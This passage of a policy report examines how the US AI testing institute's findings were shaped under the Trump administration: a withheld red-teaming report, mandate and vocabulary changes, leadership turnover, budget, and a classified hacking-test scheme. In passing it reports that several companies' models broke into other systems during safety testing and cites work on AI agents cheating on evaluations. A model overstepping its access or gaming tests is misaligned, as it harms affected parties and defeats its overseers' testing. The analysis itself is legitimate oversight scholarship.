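None of the Arlington findings appear in the pilot report's tester instructions or results tables. In June 2026, the Arlington report was also missing from NIST's list of Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) documents.

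The organisers have added little. In their October 2025 paper, Kennedy and colleagues describe the design of the Arlington exercise but give no results, promising to discuss the "scientifically significant results" in a conference talk. They name NIST as their partner in the online round but attribute the Arlington round to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner", although Axios had linked NIST to both rounds fourteen months earlier. Another agency may have been involved, or the organisers may have had a reason to stop naming NIST.

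The delay did the least harm to the companies whose systems were tested, since their representatives attended the testing and could start fixing the flaws. But for ten months, until WIRED's story, a business choosing one of these tools could not learn from the government that testers had broken the tool's safeguards. By the time the story ran, the companies had had time to change their products, so even an accurate list of attacks would have been a poor guide to the versions on sale.

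The findings on AI 600-1 would have stayed useful for longer. Companies were using AI 600-1 to decide which risks to test for, and they could have avoided or rewritten the categories that didn't work. The findings were also useful to NIST's own staff once the Action Plan told them to revise the framework. If NIST had published the report, outsiders could have compared the parts testers found unworkable with the parts the administration wanted removed.

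Humane Intelligence ran a similar exercise with Singapore's government in late 2024, covering nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues write that the exercise produced data for building new benchmarks and identified areas for further work, which Singapore's government is now pursuing.

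## How new political leadership changes the subjects and the language

The officials who held back the Arlington report had to guess what the next administration would dislike, but Trump's appointees soon began to put their preferences in writing. Between March 2025 and September 2026, the administration rewrote the terms for the US institute's research partners, gave the institute a new mandate, told NIST to revise its main guidance on AI risk, and replaced the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch. Most of these changes concern the agenda and the wording, where elected leaders have the best claim to decide, but some come close to deciding results.

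### New terms for research partners

The institute does part of its research through a consortium of companies, universities and non-profits, whose members sign a cooperative research and development agreement. In March 2025, WIRED reported that NIST had sent members a new version of the agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected members to contribute, and now asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". It had also removed language encouraging work on models that discriminate by gender, race, age or wealth, and on tools for labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin.

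The agreement covers only joint work with the institute, so a university could still study fairness with its own money. The government also remained interested in bias. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among Trump's achievements a July 2025 order against federal use of AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas".

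Testers can look for racial and political bias in much the same way. They might give a model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, or pairs of requests that differ only in the political party mentioned. They then count how often the model treats one side worse and check whether chance could explain the difference. Much of the earlier work on method therefore stays useful, although politicians have changed which comparisons the government wants.

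### The mandate before and after June 2025

Trump set the general direction in January 2025 with an order titled *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In June, Lutnick gave the institute its new name and list of tasks.

The old mandate was spread over several documents. The trade publication MeriTalk summarises it as leading American efforts on AI safety and trust, including the evaluation of advanced models. The Commerce Department's November 2023 announcement added standards for authenticating AI-generated content and test environments for studying risks. In October 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum that listed the dangerous abilities the institute should test for. The table compares these with the Commerce Department's June 2025 list.

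| Subject | Before June 2025 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relations with developers | Main government contact for voluntary testing | Kept, in nearly the same words |
| Hacking, biological and chemical weapons | Named as abilities to test | Kept, as examples of "demonstrable risks" |
| Models that act maliciously on their own or automate the development of dangerous models | Named as abilities to test | Not named |
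| Guidelines | Safety, security and testing | Measuring and improving security |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not named |
| Known effects of AI on people | Test environments for researchers | Not named |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Assess rivals' models, who is adopting them, and whether they contain backdoors |
| Foreign regulation | No task | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

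Almost all of the national security testing survived. Lutnick introduced his three examples of demonstrable risks with "such as", so staff may still test for others. But "demonstrable" favours dangers that someone can already show over dangers that may appear in later models. Managers could therefore cite his wording either to stop or to continue research on models that evade human control.

The change from "safety" to "security" matters because security usually means protection against an attacker, while safety also covers harm without one, as when a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose. Britain had made the same change to its institute's name four months earlier, without a change of government.

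Lutnick gave his reasons in the press release, arguing that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promising that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". This is hard to follow as a description of the institute, because its guidance was voluntary and it could not limit anyone. He may have had the rest of Biden's policy in mind, including the mandatory reporting of safety tests, which Trump had already revoked. Voluntary guidance can also become a burden if customers or courts expect companies to follow it. But Lutnick kept the testing of unreleased models, which is probably the most intrusive thing the institute does.

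Opposing foreign regulation is the only task on the list that asks the institute to argue for a position. If staff find that an American model is dangerous, a foreign government can cite the finding to support regulation that the institute is supposed to resist. This gives managers a reason to soften or delay the result. NIST has always had a duty to help American industry compete, and its scientists have lived with that tension for decades, but they seldom had to measure how dangerous an industry's products were while also representing that industry's interests abroad.

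Lutnick's 2025 list has changed little. Apart from the new term, the main change in the version on NIST's website in late November 2026 is that "NIST staff" replaces both mentions of the Information Technology Laboratory, the part of NIST that ran the ARIA programme.

### The unfinished revision of the risk framework

In July 2025, the AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023. The instruction on diversity would change the framework's advice that organisations prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks, on the theory that a team with varied backgrounds will notice more problems. Material on false information and environmental damage is more prominent in AI 600-1, the companion on generative AI that the Arlington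 participants tried to use. The plan doesn't mention AI 600-1 by name, so it is unclear whether NIST has to revise that too.

NIST does not appear to have published a revised framework in the sixteen months since. The Commerce Department's *Artificial Intelligence* page notes that the plan gives NIST a part in many of its recommended actions, but it doesn't report any progress on the revision. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last updated on September 30, 2026, still uses the framework's old name. It also links to a concept note for applying the framework to critical infrastructure, which suggests that NIST is building on the framework while the revision is pending.

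The wait for a revised AI Risk Management Framework is not suspicious in itself. NIST took about eighteen months to produce the original, from its first request for information to publication, and released two drafts for comment. If it follows the same process, outsiders will be able to compare the new drafts with the 2023 text line by line and read the objections. Quietly editing the existing document would be quicker but much harder to defend.

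Congress has also limited what NIST can delete. The National AI Initiative Act requires the framework to include common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, including safety, fairness and bias. The Act's list does not include misinformation, workforce diversity or climate change, the three subjects named in the Action Plan, so an administration can drop them without breaking the law. To drop fairness, it would need Congress to change the Act.

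### From "artificial" to "super"

Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* that Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since at least July 2025, when he launched the Action Plan. He tried "supreme intelligence" in December, opened a poll on his social network in September 2026, and announced "Super Intelligence" at the United Nations three days later. A week after that, he signed the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), in which he declared that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old term "in any applicable setting".

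The order renames artificial intelligence "super intelligence" but keeps the existing legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. An ordinary spam filter meets that definition. *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, copies the legal definition but replaces "Artificial" with "[Super]". Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. That deadline fell on November 28.

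Researchers already used the word "superintelligence" for something else. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) calls it "an existing term of art". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that it typically refers to a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities. The industry usually writes it as one word and the order uses two capitalised words, but the two forms sound the same when spoken.

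The double meaning could affect legislation. In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Under the researchers' definition, the ban would stop companies from building machines that surpass people, but the federal definition would extend it to spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, has said that Congress will use "SI" only for a frontier model at or near the level the older term describes.

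The overlap is especially awkward for the US institute, which tests how capable models are. Its staff may one day need to report whether a model has become superintelligent in the older sense, but official language no longer has a separate term for that. An accurate report could say that a "super intelligence" system is not superintelligent, which would confuse nearly everyone.

### How NIST applied the order

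The day after Trump signed the order, NIST updated its main AI page, which dates from 2017 and is now titled "Super intelligence". In October it invited comments on a guide to managing technology risk across a whole company. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists the fields that such risk management covers, with "super intelligence" right after "Internet of Things". A reader who knows only the older meaning of "super intelligence" would think that NIST was advising companies about superhuman machines.

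The new term has also been applied to events that took place before the order. On May 14, 2026, more than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on how organisations should respond when AI systems fail or come under attack. Trump signed the order four and a half months later. The workshop report, which NIST announced in November in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), presents the participants' views as views on "SI incidents". A future historian who doesn't know about the order could easily conclude that NIST was using the term in May.

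The same report is evidence that some safety work has continued under another label, which would be missed by judging the agency only on how often it uses the word "safety". The report covers harm from attacks and misuse, as well as from malfunction and unintended actions, which engineers normally call safety problems. NIST also plans to update its guidelines on responding to security incidents and to look at new resources for model developers.

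Document numbers have changed along with the vocabulary. NIST's standard catalogue of attacks on machine learning had been in the AI 100-2 series since its first edition. The November draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), is SP 2400-102, and NIST calls the previous series "historical" on the draft's web page. The title is the same, so readers can still recognise the catalogue, and citations of the earlier editions still work.

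The technical terms in the draft are mostly unchanged. NIST describes its terminology as consistent with the research literature, and researchers' names for the main attacks don't contain the word "artificial". In data poisoning, for example, an attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from, and the name fits whatever the government calls the model. The draft's five authors include a researcher from UK AISI, and British readers can follow it once they learn one substitution.

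The change in terms has made searching harder. The draft's web page still lists "artificial intelligence" as a keyword, so a search for the old term can find it, although the page's summary uses "SI". Other pages may not have kept the old keywords. Searching for "super intelligence" brings up federal documents about ordinary software mixed with decades of writing on hypothetical machines. The abbreviation is worse, at least at NIST, because "SI" also stands for the International System of Units, the metric system, on which NIST is the American authority and has published guides for years. Anyone who wants a complete list of NIST's work on AI now has to search for both terms and then remove the documents about measurement units. Specific technical terms such as "data poisoning" or "uplift" are safer to search for.

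NIST has left older material unchanged. The institute's page still links to a research post called "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations" and to a summer assessment of a Chinese model under the name CAISI. The order allows this, and the State Department similarly exempted legal language and historical records when it extended the new term to emails, speeches and job titles, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*.

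Usage elsewhere varies. Giella found that an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence for science" lists twelve projects, half of which have "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government does. Dinner (2026) reports in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* that NASA officials pushed to speed up changes to digital systems while employees raised concerns.

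The greater risk for NIST may be outside the United States. Wiley Rein's lawyers warn in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that federal language could drift away from the terms in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. NIST writes guidance so that engineers in different organisations can mean the same thing by the same word. It has also been ordered to secure American dominance of international standards, which means working with committees whose documents all use "artificial intelligence".

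### Democratic direction or distortion of science

Defenders of these changes can point out that the previous priorities were political too. Biden's 2023 order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, opens with a list of possible harms that includes "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation", along with lost jobs and threats to national security. That list did not come from experiments, which can measure how often a model gives voters false information but can't settle whether a public laboratory should spend its budget studying that or biological weapons. Biden's officials chose the word "safety" for the institute's name and asked research partners for skills in "AI fairness". Voters then elected someone who had campaigned against Biden's AI policy. If the first set of choices was legitimate, replacing them seems legitimate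 too.

Critics can reply that a measurement agency relies on its vocabulary to do its work and should change it for technical reasons. Trump's stated reason in July 2025 was that he "can't stand" the word "artificial". The order gives a more substantial reason, that the new term better captures the technology's "rapidly advancing capabilities". But that is a claim about what the systems can do, which the institute exists to determine. The claim is plausible for some frontier models and wrong for a spam filter, and the order applies the term to both. Trump has also called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", according to Giella, and scientists who have to be careful about their wording may become cautious about their conclusions too. That is a guess, though it would fit what WIRED's sources said about the Arlington report.

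Neither argument covers all four changes. The new terms for partners and most of the June 2025 mandate concern the agenda. The administration announced the mandate openly, other laboratories can study the subjects it left out, and the next Secretary can restore them. In the meantime, though, the government might not collect the missing measurements, and a later administration can't test the 2025 version of a model if the developer has withdrawn it. The exception is the mandate to oppose foreign regulation, which gives the institute a stake in its test results.

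A simple way to check a change of wording is to put the old term back and see whether any sentence changes meaning. The "super intelligence" order passes this check because it defines the new term by the old one. The order makes documents harder to find and easier to misread, but it doesn't change a result such as a score of 45% on a set of hacking challenges. Replacing "safety" with "security" fails the check because a guideline on security can be complete without covering accidents. That replacement is a change of agenda, and people should debate it as a choice of subject.

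Revising the framework is the most difficult case. A risk framework is partly a list of what its writers consider risks, so deleting an entry can change a conclusion. How serious this is depends on why NIST included the entry. If Biden's officials wanted it, removing it replaces one political choice with another, but if staff included it because the evidence pointed to a risk, removing it on instruction changes a result. Both reasons probably apply to much of AI 600-1, since Biden ordered NIST to write it and staff then used research and public comments to decide what to include.

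NIST could reduce the damage by stating in the revised framework which subjects it removed for policy reasons and by keeping the 2023 edition online. Companies could then see that the government had stopped giving advice on misinformation without concluding that its scientists no longer considered misinformation a risk.

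## Control through directors, budgets and reporting lines

When an administration rewrites a mandate or guideline, outsiders can compare the old and new text. Leaders can also shape findings through appointments, budgets, job security and reporting lines, but these methods leave outsiders less to compare.

### Directors and vacancies

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, started in February 2024. She had been an economic adviser in Biden's White House and had worked on his AI order, so the institute had close ties to the president from the start. She left within three weeks of Trump's inauguration. Her succession is less well documented until April 2026, when the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and, most recently, Anthropic.

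| Head | Time in post | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | Left soon after the change of president |
| Collin Burns | Four days in April 2026 | Forced out, according to press reports |
| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | Resigned |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | Also runs NIST |

Accounts differ on whether Burns had really started the job. The Washington Post, as cited by MeriTalk, reported that he lost it after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* gives the same reason. According to the Commerce Department's version, reported in Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the department chose Fall and decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still going through the formalities of joining. The department gave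 no motive, so its version doesn't contradict the one reported elsewhere.

Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. Mitchell recounts that the company had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and that Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, had declared it a risk to national security. There was also a more ordinary concern, that Burns would have overseen tests of his former employer's models. Federal ethics rules usually keep an official out of such decisions for a year. Keeping Burns out would have been awkward because Anthropic was one of only two companies that had announced testing agreements by April. But the other was OpenAI, where Burns had also worked, and the reported objection concerned only Anthropic. The difference could be because he had worked at Anthropic more recently, or because of the dispute.

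The case also matters for later appointments. Many people who know how to test frontier models learned it at a handful of companies, any of which could fall out with a president. Candidates now have to consider that risk before leaving a well-paid job.

Fall was a more conventional choice. According to Bennet, he had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, spent three years at the research organisation MITRE, and was advising the deputy commerce secretary when he took over. The department gave no reason when he resigned in July (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*), but a Commerce official told Axios that it had always meant the appointment to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). That may be true, but in its April statement the department called Fall "the next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring, without suggesting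 that his stay would be short. He left weeks after the administration reportedly halted the institute's public reports on models, though none of these accounts connects the two events.

The department said in July that it expected to name a new director "in the coming weeks". The Associated Press reported on November 8, sixteen weeks later, that there was still no permanent director. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, was still doing both jobs. The department has no deadline for filling the post, because the federal law that limits how long an acting official can serve covers only posts that need Senate confirmation, and this one doesn't.

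A vacancy can affect findings even if the acting head is a good, well-meaning scientist. A full-time director can spend a week arguing with a company's lawyers over a draft, but Raman also has to oversee the rest of NIST, including its work on atomic clocks and building materials. When reports need someone to push them through review, a busy acting head can delay them unintentionally. A permanent director could also resign in protest, which would attract attention, while an acting head who stepped down would just return to their other job.

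### A budget of $10 million

According to the AP story, the institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Congress had authorised more than nine times the institute's allocation for all of NIST's AI work in 2025, but an authorisation only permits spending, and separate laws have to provide the money.

If one specialist costs roughly $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people at the American institute and leave nothing for computers, contractors or travel. On the same assumption, the British budget would pay for 320. Both institutes have other expenses, so neither number is an actual headcount, but the gap is large enough to affect what each can attempt. The American institute has also lost staff, and in a group this small two or three resignations could end work on a whole subject.

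Testing is expensive. When the US institute tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it allowed up to 40,000 messages per model in its hacking challenges, or 200,000 across o1 and the four comparison models, and staff had to run the o1 tests twice. Models that work for hours on a single task cost far more to test.

An institute that can't pay for all the testing it needs to do has to rely on others. A developer can help by waiving its usage fees, lending engineers or supplying a version of the model that works with the testers' software, but it can withdraw this help after an unwelcome report. More money would make the institute less dependent, since it could hire its own engineers, write more private tests and run open-weight models on its own machines. But even a large budget wouldn't guarantee access to unreleased models.

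The companies also have some influence over the budget. By August 2026, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, ABC News reports. The company may want a competent tester, and a good result from a respected one would help it sell its models to cautious customers. But if the institute comes to depend on the companies' lobbying for its money from Congress, its managers will have another reason not to offend the companies.

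Other agencies provide what the institute lacks, mainly access to classified information and specialists like those who helped with the o1 tests. An agency that lends experts can take them back when it has more urgent work, or when its leaders dislike the direction of a study. It may also want to do the institute's work itself. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House in June 2026 over who gets to review the most powerful models. A well-funded institute could keep working through such a fight, but one with 40 people or fewer could lose much of its work to an agency that has its own hackers and computers.

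### The informal line to the White House

Since April 2026 the White House has played a growing part in running the institute, outside the legal chain of command. This began when Secretary Lutnick asked Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage the institute, according to a senior Commerce official cited by The Information and relayed by Reuters.

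Members of Congress noticed that authority had moved away from NIST. On June 26, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, not to anyone at NIST, about the halt to public reports (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Lutnick had once been out of favour, partly because colleagues thought he lacked a firm grip on his department's jurisdiction, but was back in favour by mid-June. A Secretary whose standing is this unsteady may find it hard to protect a small unit from the president's advisers, or may see little reason to try.

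Kratsios and Cairncross were also the two officials named in the reported October plan to move three of the institute's senior staff to the White House. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI.

Four weeks later, the AP reported the request for informal reporting to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew of the continuing conversations and stayed anonymous to avoid repercussions for current staff. The story doesn't identify the office or who made the request, or describe what staff now report. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. The October account relied on serving officials and the AP on former ones, so the general direction is fairly well supported.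 Neither account establishes that the three officials have moved.

Critics told the AP they feared the institute's findings "could be altered or muted in deference to the tech industry", though the story gives no example of this happening. It could happen without an order. Suppose a tester mentions an alarming early result on a weekly call with a White House aide, who asks whether the team has considered a different method, or whether the report could wait until after a trade deal. The tester reruns the study and the report slips by two months. Both requests might be reasonable, but after a few such calls, staff would know which subjects lead to questions.

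An informal reporting line also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a decision. The science adviser and the national cyber director are both Senate-confirmed, so a committee can call them to testify, but the committee has to know which of them, if either, made the decision.

Others argue that closeness to Trump could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The claim about prominence is plausible. A finding about a new model's hacking skills is of little use if it sits in a Commerce Department inbox while the president's advisers write policy without it. But funding had not increased by November, when the allocation was still $10 million. The institute could also gain prominence without relying on informal contact if staff briefed the White House in writing, through Raman, and kept copies of their messages and the replies.

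The reporting line may already have changed again, because Cairncross left the White House in November. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and Trump's AI czar, is filling the post until the Senate confirms a successor (Sabin, 2026, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*). There is no public account of whether Cairncross's share in running the institute went with his office. If it did, the institute, which was set up to publish measurements, now answers in part to the head of the intelligence agencies.

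### Job security

Most NIST scientists are career civil servants. To dismiss one, an agency normally has to give notice and reasons, hear the employee's reply and defend its decision if the employee appeals to the Merit Systems Protection Board. This protection is one of the main reasons a government scientist can report bad results for a minister's favourite project and keep their job.

In February 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, the federal personnel agency, finalised a rule that weakens protection against dismissal for some career employees. The rule creates a category called Schedule Policy/Career for career posts that influence policy. Trump had ordered the change on his first day back in office, reviving a plan from the end of his first term. Employees in the category lose the usual dismissal procedures and the right of appeal, so an agency can dismiss them quickly. The rule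 forbids dismissing them for their political views but leaves each agency to enforce that ban on itself. The Office of Personnel Management estimated that about 50,000 posts would qualify, around 2% of the federal workforce. No post moves into the category until the president decides to put it there.

Whether a NIST scientist's post falls into the policy category depends on its duties, since scientists are neither covered nor exempt as a group. Someone who only designs hacking tests and scores the answers is a poor fit. But drafting guidance or working with policy proposals before they become public can put a post in the category, and some of the institute's staff do both. NIST could argue that its guidelines aren't policy because they are technical and voluntary. An administration that wanted the posts moved could respond that companies and agencies follow them. Senior staff who decide how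 a report describes its results would be the most exposed, since they are also the most likely to advise on policy.

Many institute employees may have little protection against dismissal. New federal employees usually serve a probationary period of one or two years, during which an agency can dismiss them with few formalities, and an institute founded in late 2023 has had many new employees. In early 2025 the administration dismissed thousands of probationary workers across the government, including some at NIST. A manager can also stop a line of research without dismissing anyone, by assigning the scientist to other work.

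No public account describes an institute scientist losing a job over a result. The AP's two sources evidently thought that current staff could suffer just because former officials had talked to a reporter. A tester who shares that worry might soften the conclusions in a first draft, and no reviewer would see the stronger version.

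## Classified testing and the June 2026 halt to public reports

In the summer of 2026, the administration began restricting the release of findings more openly. President Trump ordered a classified test of AI models' hacking ability, and a week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the US institute to stop publishing its reports on models.

### Mythos and the draft order

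The change began with Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic was worried enough about the model's hacking ability to hold back a full public release. It instead let a limited group of companies and organisations use Mythos to look for security flaws, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Attackers could use the same ability to break into systems, so the restriction gave defenders a head start.

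Until then, the administration had shown little interest in testing models for safety. By early May it was considering a plan to have the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The office of Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, had just held two meetings with companies and trade groups about Mythos and the wider security problem.

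A draft executive order would have given the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models. CyberScoop reported that Trump postponed it hours before the planned announcement. *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (Ars Technica, 2026) reported that some chief executives received their invitations too late to attend the signing but still signalled support. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, shortened the testing period to 30 days.

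### How Executive Order 14409 works

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains the testing scheme. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 60 days to set it up, until August 1.

They first had to build a "classified benchmarking process" to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The process covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside it.

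The agencies also had to set the threshold of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives the final decision to the NSA director but doesn't make clear what that decision covers. One sentence mentions both the threshold and the sharing of assessments with developers and researchers, and the next gives "such a determination" to the director. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads this as power both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. In a June letter, Senator Budd's office read it as power over sharing as well.

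Before deciding, the NSA director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The director does not have to consult the Commerce Secretary or the NIST director, who are among the officials the three agencies must consult while designing the scheme.

Developers can then ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners". The order sets no minimum. The partners get the model before the public does, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. A company could, for example, give a model to the government on September 1, to the partners on October 1 and to the public in December. The company might change the model between the government's tests and the public release.

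The trusted partners are organisations that get early access to a covered model so they can strengthen their defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives companies that run critical infrastructure as an example. Developers and the government choose the partners together, and the order gives no criteria for choosing them. Early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable, so companies that don't get it will want to know why they weren't chosen.

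Taking part is voluntary, and Trump added that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. But Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS that the administration forced Anthropic to disable a powerful new model on security grounds, and competitors who saw this may not feel free to decline. In early July, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such steps affect companies' compliance.

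The order doesn't mention the US institute. The institute's mandate on NIST's website is still to "lead unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security, and the order doesn't withdraw that task or forbid publication. The institute can also contribute to classified work, since its May agreements with developers allow for such testing. But it no longer has the leading role on hacking, the subject that worried the administration most.

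The administration had cut a third of the staff at CISA, one of the agencies that replaced the institute, and forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy organisation. The order provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisations should do the technical work of building the benchmark, or with what resources. Some officials believed the order gave a new group a job the institute already did, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal.

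### The reported halt

According to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's June 9 story, unnamed sources said that administration officials had directed the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The story named Cairncross as one of the officials responsible and linked the instruction to fears that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The institute would keep testing and working with other agencies.

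The sourcing is fairly good but narrow. Hsiao notes that the Journal's report cited multiple people familiar with the matter, and it named a responsible official, which is a specific claim that others could deny. But Gizmodo's and Hsiao's accounts both rely on the Journal's story, and Senator Budd's letter also cites it, so none of them independently confirms it. No written instruction has become public.

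In her reply to the Journal, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the halt. She said that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed. The White House and the institute did not immediately answer Gizmodo's questions.

Accounts also differ on whether the instruction was temporary. Gizmodo describes a pause tied to the order, while Hsiao and Budd describe an instruction to stop. If it was a pause, it could have ended in August, when the White House said it had finished the framework, but nobody has announced that it did.

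In May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website on the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That was before Trump signed the order, so the order can't fully explain the administration's reticence.

### The framework finished in August

On August 3 a White House official said that the voluntary framework was "complete by the deadline". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Trump's order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and outsiders had expected to read the framework. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

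White House staff went through the document with selected companies the next day. They didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, so even companies that attended have had to rely largely on memory, Axios reported in September. The public's information comes from people briefed on those meetings.

According to those people, the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models and places no restrictions on them after release. During the 30-day review, companies would limit employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials from several offices would take part. Axios also reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their final form.

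Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant to what people will use. It also leaves less time to fix a serious problem, and a company that has already set a launch date has more reason to dispute the results.

Excluding open models is harder to justify on security grounds alone. A company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. One reason for the exclusion may be that anyone, including the institute, can test an open model without the developer's help. But they can do so only after release, when testing can't stop the model from spreading.

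The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents their models cause before release, according to Axios. By early August, Meta had become the third large developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing (Nolan, 2026). The public can't know whether other companies had similar incidents and didn't disclose them.

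Companies and governments outside the meetings know even less. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. Protect Democracy is suing to obtain the document.

### What came out between June and December

The institute and the rest of NIST kept publishing after June 9. NIST's list of the institute's news puts its entries in order but doesn't date them, so some dates below are only the earliest or latest possible. The items from the rest of NIST come from other sources. Among these, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a new testing platform, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) covers a draft guide.

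| Date in 2026 | Publication | Publisher | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Institute | Results for a Chinese model |
| June 9 | The Wall Street Journal reports the halt | | |
| After June 16 | Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Institute | Results for a Chinese model |
| Between the two GLM assessments | Joint test with UK AISI | Both institutes | Test; the list names no model |
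| By July 27 | AI Technology Evaluation | NIST | Testing platform |
| By August 10 | Draft AI 200-2, on designing evaluations | NIST | Method |
| After August 14 | Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Institute | Results for a Chinese model |
| After September 29 | Key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation | Institute | Guidance |
| November 24 | Draft SP 2400-801, on measuring uplift | Institute | Method |

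On November 8, the Associated Press (AP) wrote in the story carried by ABC News that the institute "has stopped publishing its research". That is not literally true, because the institute published at least two assessments of Chinese models after the reported halt. Later in the story, the AP wrote more narrowly that the institute stopped releasing "reports about how safely certain AI systems were performing". This fits the record much better if "certain" means leading American systems.

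The joint test with UK AISI may be an exception to the halt. If it covered an American model, either the halt had gaps or officials allowed this publication. British involvement could help explain the publication, because UK AISI can publish its share of joint work without American permission.

However, public reporting on American models had nearly stopped long before June. Apart from that joint test, NIST's list includes no report devoted to a named American model after the December 2024 report on OpenAI's o1. By May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations and published only a few. Since there was no regular public series to end, the reported instruction may have cancelled reports still in preparation, or made official what managers were already doing.

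The record also fits the division of work in the August framework. Closed models with strong hacking abilities go through a secret review, while the institute publishes results for open-weight Chinese models, which the framework does not cover. No official has explained the halt this way. A simpler explanation is that the administration is less worried about publicity when the models come from a rival country.

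The institute seems to have remained free to publish guidance and methods, such as how to run a test or respond to an accident, but it apparently couldn't publish its results for the American models that most of its readers use. Its advice on incidents covers the same kind of event that the framework gives companies no way to report publicly.

### Arguments for and against secrecy

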